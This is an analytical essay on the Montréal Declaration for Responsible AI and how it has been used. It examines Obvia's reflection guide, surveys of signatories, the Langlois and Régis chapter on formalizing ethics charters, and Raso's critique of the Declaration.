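The guide has no scoring system. Adding up the answers would make no sense, and the explanations matter more than the ticked boxes, because the same answer can be good or bad depending on the question. "A lot" is a good answer on whether a team has planned measures against bias (6.3) and a bad one on whether its system could lead to discrimination (6.2). On whether a system can affect users' stress (1.5), it could be either.

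In question 9.1, teams answer whether they make sure that humans "ultimately make or validate" the decisions their system recommends. The question is broader than the requirement in sub-principle 9.2 because it covers every such decision, however minor, and has no exception for lack of time. It is also weaker, because "validate" could describe the recruiter's single click, the condition that the decision be free and informed is missing, and a team can answer "somewhat" and move on to the next question.

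Marchildon and colleagues left out several of the Declaration's boldest requirements. They have no question on the rule that only humans may decide to kill (9.3), or on the claim that users' digital activity is labour that creates value (6.5). The rule on killing would be irrelevant to most offices, but the claim about labour is relevant because many companies train their systems on what users do. Marchildon and colleagues also omit the duties to tell people that an AI system made a decision about them (5.8) and to let them know when they are talking to a chatbot (5.9). These omissions are harder to understand, since a team could easily act on both duties.

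Many of the questions concern "clients or users", which is a problem in the hiring case because the client of a screening system is the employer. A team could answer honestly about its clients' well-being and privacy without thinking about the rejected applicants. The questions on discrimination and exclusion are not limited to clients or users, so they would also cover the applicants.

The guide improves on the Declaration in one respect. Its question 9.3, which has no equivalent in the Declaration, is whether the team has a procedure for tracking the different parts of its system in case of problems or legal action. Such records would help investigators find out who was responsible for a failure. The guide also has no counterpart to the Declaration's 9.5, so a team can't use the guide to excuse itself in advance.

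### What organizations have done with them

There is no known published evaluation of what teams changed after filling in the guide. *Action IA* (2024), the proceedings of an industry day that Obvia held in Montréal that June, describes plans to use the guide as a reference tool in ADOR-IA, a project to help six organizations introduce chatbots responsibly, but contains no results from those organizations. Other groups have made their own tools. Montréal Declaration Responsible AI's *Initiatives linked to the Declaration* includes a Montréal university hospital's 2022 guide to the ten principles for health care.

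More is known about the responsibility principle. In autumn 2023 Alexandre Bretel, a French doctoral student, contacted nearly 150 organizations that had signed the Declaration and interviewed about ten. In *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité*, Bretel (2023) found that those interviewed often used "responsibility" as a synonym for ethics. One organization associated it with democratic governance, in which each member has one vote. Another wanted to teach young people the golden rule. At a third, the engineers delegated responsibility to an ethicist who followed the project from design to market.

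The same respondent thought a system's designers should answer for every consequence of its algorithms, which is close to the opposite of 9.5. Another wanted the supplier and the user to share responsibility. A third insisted that humans must always remain responsible for decisions, as 9.1 requires. These organizations had signed the Declaration but evidently still disagreed about who should answer for harm.

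Bretel concluded that the Declaration's concepts didn't seem to need updating, even for generative AI, though the recommendations attached to them might. He also wrote that a more precise definition of responsibility would help research and make it clearer who is covered when damage occurs. His interviews support the second conclusion better than the first. He reported that responsibility had received more attention than any other principle, but it was also the main subject of his questions. About ten willing respondents can't represent 150 signatories. Bretel was also close to the Declaration, since Dilhac was one of his three supervisors and Université de Montréal helped fund his research.

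According to *Action IA*, Antoine Congost of IVADO, a Montréal AI research consortium, said at Obvia's industry day that most signatories still found the Declaration relevant and that it helped their reputations, but that few reported any changes inside their organizations. Some found the principles too theoretical to apply, and some saw ethics as an obstacle to competitiveness. Congost had earlier helped promote the Declaration, so he had little reason to understate its effects.

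The most concrete example from that day is EmoScienS, a company whose software reads people's facial expressions while they are at a screen and shows them which emotions they have been feeling. This use is sensitive because 3.2 protects the intimacy of emotions. Pierrich Plusquellec, a co-founder who is also Obvia's scientific director for work with industry, said that his team had used the Declaration's principles from early in the design. The company stores no images, users decide when to turn the software on, and only they can see their data. This is the co-founder's own account, but an outsider could check each of those choices.

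## How Langlois uses the Declaration in arguments about AI ethics

Congost told Obvia's industry day that few signatories had seen any internal change. Langlois and Catherine Régis had discussed this problem three years earlier in a book chapter, *Analyzing the Contribution of Ethical Charters to Building the Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2021). *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence for Humanity* (2021), a notice from JusticIA, a research collective that Régis co-directs, describes the chapter's subject as the role of charters in AI governance, "through their formalization process and their potential for legal developments". The Declaration is one of several charters in the chapter. Langlois and Régis had both helped to make it as members of its scientific committee, but their verdict is fairly reserved.

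### Why charters need formalization

Langlois and Régis credit charters with starting a useful discussion. By 2020 researchers had counted 84 sets of AI guidelines, and governments, companies and universities had begun to take positions on what "good AI" means. The charters' lack of legal force may even have helped, because people can debate a principle more candidly when it won't immediately become a legal duty.

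It also left room for ethics-washing, in which a company uses ethics for publicity or to delay regulation. Langlois and Régis cite researchers who found that industry lobbies worked to delay AI rules and that discussion groups replaced demanding principles with vaguer ones. Critics also objected that expert groups had few ethicists compared with company representatives, and few members from poorer countries. Ethics-washing also discredits charters written in good faith if people come to dismiss all AI ethics as marketing.

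Even when a charter is honest, a developer who reads in it that a system must be just doesn't learn what to change in the code. Langlois and Régis cite a 2019 study by Miller and Coldicott in which 79% of technology workers wanted more practical resources to help with ethical questions.

Their remedy is to formalize a charter, which means letting it influence strategy and planning and applying it throughout the life of an AI system, starting before the design. The idea comes from research on organizational ethics, a field that grew from the end of the 1980s after a crisis of trust in public institutions. For the charter to work as a norm, senior managers have to promote it clearly. At the company that screens job applicants, formalization might mean giving a recruiter the time and authority to overturn the software's rejections, and having someone test each new version for discrimination.

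Some philosophers object that ethics is a way of questioning values, and that if an organization turns it into procedures, employees will follow the procedures and stop asking questions. Langlois and Régis accept that this can happen. They want ethics both to regulate conduct and to keep people able to reflect on it, and they argue that applied ethics has to work case by case anyway. The aim is reasonable, but they don't explain what would keep a procedure from becoming routine.

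### Malherbe's three aims

Langlois and Régis assess AI charters using a framework from the philosopher Malherbe, who gave ethics three aims. Ethics should create spaces where professionals and the public can deliberate about values and norms. It should give them tools for judging the ethical results of their decisions. It should also lead people to rethink how they organize work, professional practice, management and life in society.

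Langlois and Régis find that the Declaration addresses deliberation and tools. They write that there is not enough information to measure its impact on work and institutions. The finding on deliberation is well supported, since hundreds of people took part in the co-construction. The finding on tools is weaker because they support it with the same consultation, and a hospital manager can't use a discussion in a library to judge last month's decisions. Obvia's reflection guide would have been a better example, but the French original came out only in 2021.

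Their wording may also help clarify Langlois's own role. They say co-construction was chosen to "validate" the Declaration's principles, and Université Laval uses the same word for her part in the project. Her validation could therefore have included reviewing the public's contributions as well as approving the final text.

Langlois and Régis consider *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), from the engineering association IEEE, the charter closest to changing how people work. The IEEE converted the charter's principles into a series of practice standards, numbered P7000 to P7010, which engineers can build into their procedures and certifiers can check for compliance. But Langlois and Régis say only that the standards will matter if they gain recognition through certification. They preferred the IEEE's charter because it had a more plausible way to affect practice, but they had no evidence that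 it had already done so.

Signature counts measure support for the Declaration, so they can't fill the gap in the evidence on it. A 2021 presentation reported 2,369 citizens and 198 organizations as signatories, and there is no known newer count. In *Action IA*, Congost says that organizations read the Declaration as a general ethical charter, which encouraged some whose work isn't directly about computing to sign. He adds that it helps signatories attract talent, funding and partners. An organization could want these benefits without intending to change how it builds or buys software.

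Congost described the Declaration's practical effect as limited, "or at least difficult to assess", and said incentives such as regulation and certification were still too rare. The evidence on work and institutions is therefore roughly the same as what Langlois and Régis found in 2021.

### Dialogue with the people affected

Langlois and Régis also argue that a charter's authority should rest on "legitimacy of proximity", an idea they take from the French historian Pierre Rosanvallon. In their version, this legitimacy depends on dialogue and on people's ability to discuss and take part in decisions that have a real effect on their lives. For example, a hospital seeking it for a system that ranks emergency patients would need to involve patients and nurses as well as the engineers and an ethicist. Langlois and Régis think such deliberation makes ethics "a political choice" and helps maintain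 trust in AI.

The Declaration meets this standard only in part. The citizen cafés were open to anybody, but open attendance doesn't ensure that the people a system affects most will come.

The way Langlois and Régis connect legitimacy with acceptance raises a deeper difficulty. Under one definition they quote, a decision is legitimate for people who perceive it as complying with social norms they consider positive. But people can be wrong about whether it complies. If the hiring company held a friendly, well-run meeting, applicants might trust software that rejects women more often than equally qualified men. Dialogue would help only if applicants could see the rejection rates and had some power to change the system.

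### From Principle 9 to a patient's consent

Langlois and Régis don't expect ethics to replace law. Legal provisions were the most common proposal in the Declaration's consultation. Existing law on contracts, negligence and crime covers some of AI's harms, but Langlois and Régis see gaps on matters such as consent to the use of data and decisions that nobody can explain. They add that unclear law can discourage useful technology, and point to research in health care, where professionals resist AI partly because they don't know what their legal responsibilities would be.

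While a technology is new, legislators can shape it but don't understand it well enough to act. By the time they understand it, companies have invested heavily and the public is used to it. Langlois and Régis call this a "paradigm freeze". They consider charters useful in the meantime because they identify priorities for legislators and may influence designs before habits form.

Some principles are much easier than others to turn into law. A bare principle of justice doesn't establish who owes what to whom, so it creates no duty a court could enforce. Respect for autonomy is easier because many legal systems already have rules about it. Langlois and Régis consider the Declaration a good source for legal reform because it is detailed and comes with a separate report of policy recommendations.

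As an example, they report that Lutun and Régis, in separate works from 2019, used Principle 9 to recommend giving patients the right to consent to a physician's use of AI tools, not just to know about it.

This argument can start from sub-principle 9.2, which requires that a human being's final decision be free and informed. If the final decision about treatment is the patient's, and software has shaped the doctor's advice, a patient who has never heard of the software is not fully informed. This establishes a right to know. A right to consent goes further, because it would let the patient accept the operation but refuse the software. Sub-principle 9.2 doesn't mention consent, so the argument needs another premise, perhaps from the principle of autonomy.

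Régis was citing her own work, and both works were proposals by researchers. The example shows that lawyers can argue from the Declaration, but not that a legislature or court has adopted the result.

Langlois and Régis want an intergovernmental organization such as the United Nations (UN) to lead on international rules for AI. The UN is relatively distant from private industry, can bring senior officials together and can make use of international law. They see a valid case for at least some binding rules, arguably in a treaty. Treaties are slow and costly to negotiate and hard to revise, but a binding trade agreement is likely to override a voluntary principle on AI when the two conflict. They expect the best framework to combine binding and non-binding rules.

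A UN process fits poorly with legitimacy of proximity, because a global body is far from the people its rules affect. Indigenous participants in the 2020 UNESCO consultation had already objected to an agenda set without them. Langlois and Régis admit that existing charters underrepresent poorer countries and minority groups, but they don't explain how a UN process would avoid the same problem.

### The warning against checklists

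Langlois uses the Declaration differently in *L'éthique au cœur de l'IA*, a 2023 report she wrote with Dilhac, Marchildon and five others. According to Obvia's summary, *Ethics at the heart of AI*, the report argues for an ethics of reflection and dialogue and highlights the method used to build the Declaration. Langlois and her co-authors were offering the workshops as a model, as well as the principles that came out of them.

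Langlois presented the report in Geneva on 17 November 2023. Geneva Graduate Institute's *Ethics at the Heart of AI* (2023) quotes the report's claim that "there is no such thing as 'ready-made' ethics", and its objection to judging developers against predetermined criteria. The report was a joint work, so these words can't be credited to Langlois alone, but she made the same point in an interview with Jérôme Duberry of the institute's Tech Hub. In Université Laval's summary of the interview, she warns that a checklist approach could reduce ethics to a formality, and calls for mandatory ethics courses.

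The report recommends training that includes the humanities and social sciences, support for ethical competence among developers and lawmakers, public events, participatory spaces for evaluating technologies, and interdisciplinary committees in universities and public organizations. The committee recommendation doesn't cover private companies, where much of the formalization would have to happen.

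Obvia's own reflection guide, which Marchildon also worked on, is a questionnaire with boxes to tick. The warning mostly doesn't apply to the guide as designed, because it has no scoring system and depends on a team's explanations. Marchildon and colleagues also intended it to keep changing with the needs and experience of its users.

A manager could still treat it as a checklist, ticking 41 boxes in an afternoon, leaving the comment spaces blank and filing the form as proof of good conduct. Formalization could make this harder if the organization required several people to answer separately and then discuss their disagreements, or easier if it only checked that a form was on file.

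Langlois also sits on the advisory board of Z-Inspection, a less checklist-like process for assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy. According to Obvia's *New Partnership with Z-Inspection®*, assessors write scenarios about how people and the technology would interact and use them to find ethical problems and tensions.

### Advice to the Canadian government

Langlois's latest known use of the Declaration is in *Government Consultation on National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (Saba and Langlois, 2025), submitted to the Canadian government in October 2025. The credits attribute the research and writing to Félix-Arnaud Morin-Bertrand, a research professional at Obvia, so the wording may not be Langlois's, though as a named author she shares responsibility for the positions in it.

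The Declaration is the basis of the reflection guide there, which Saba and Langlois present as a way for teams to identify ethical issues at each stage of a system's life. They write that several tools and guides have helped organizations build ethical principles into their practices, which would be progress on the aim that lacked evidence in 2021, but they cite no organization that changed anything as a result.

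They then urge Ottawa to align with a different text, UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. Langlois and Régis had mentioned in 2021 that experts were starting to draft it. It gives them the UN leadership they wanted, though it isn't binding. Obvia had a stake in this advice because it already had a mandate to lead Quebec's research committee for UNESCO's readiness assessment, which evaluates how prepared a government is to apply the Recommendation.

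That assessment began on 27 February 2026, with Dilhac guiding it for Obvia. According to Obvia's *Faire le point sur l’intégration responsable de l’IA au Québec* (2026), it has more than 120 questions, mostly qualitative, and no scores or rankings. UNESCO was due to publish the final report in autumn 2026. Langlois is not among the 17 members of the steering committee.

Another part of the submission continues the 2021 argument without mentioning the Declaration. Saba and Langlois recommend combining legislation with voluntary initiatives, according to how automated a system is and how far its effects reach. With Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin, who is also in the Declaration's printed credits, they lead a research project on how voluntary standards on human capital and sustainable development can become regulation.

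### Raso's critique

Raso's 2024 article in the *McGill Law Journal* challenges this use of the Declaration most directly. She treats the Declaration as self-regulation that resembles public law but has no means of enforcement. Engineers and lawyers also have broad ethical principles, but these are backed by licences, complaints procedures and officials who can impose penalties. She doesn't discuss the chapter by Langlois and Régis, which answers some of her objections better than the Declaration does.

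Raso's main philosophical objection is to the Declaration's contrast between artificial and natural intelligence. The preamble lists tasks, such as processing large quantities of information, "of which natural intelligence alone was thought capable". Raso replies that no individual ever processed information on that scale alone. A census, for example, has always needed clerks, forms, filing systems and a government department. If software, databases and officials together produce a bad decision, principles that contrast the machine with the individual will leave out most of what went wrong.

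Formalization is a good answer to this because it applies to the whole organization. Langlois and Régis want to change decision processes, professional practices and management, which is close to where Raso wants specific obligations. Raso would add audits throughout a system's life and datasheets describing the data behind it, and an organization could adopt both when formalizing a charter.

Langlois and Régis also share Raso's view that principles without enforcement are not enough, and they look to certification and law for that enforcement. Until those are in place, formalization depends on the managers it is supposed to restrain. Raso's example is Google, which had a formal Ethical AI team, but the team had no protection when its work became inconvenient. By Raso's account, Google fired the team's co-lead, Timnit Gebru, in December 2020 after Gebru refused to withdraw a paper on the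 dangers of large language models.

Raso complains that the Declaration treats AI's harms as future risks. This complaint applies less to Langlois and Régis, who open by saying that AI systems introduced without ethical reflection have already increased discrimination. But formalization starts from a charter, so it keeps the charter's omissions. A police force could build all ten principles into its facial recognition procedures without ever asking whether it should use facial recognition at all.

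Raso is less convincing on the Declaration's history. She describes its architects as computer scientists, moral philosophers and legal scholars, which leaves out Langlois (industrial relations), Lehoux (public health) and Abrassart (design). She also says that the public record doesn't show who took part or what they discussed, although the organizers listed the participants who agreed to be named and described several discussions at length. She is right that the consultation relied on hypothetical cases, since the workshop stories were set in 2025.

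Raso's remedy is an "agonistic" process that invites dissent and includes scholars who are critical of the technology. She values open disagreement even if it never ends in agreement, because it can feed protest and campaigns for regulation. Langlois and her co-authors also want a plurality of viewpoints, but in the passage that the Geneva Graduate Institute quotes, its purpose is to "build the commonalities" for living with technology. A workshop on Langlois's model could include someone who wanted to ban hiring software, but the aim would be to find something that person and the employer could both accept.
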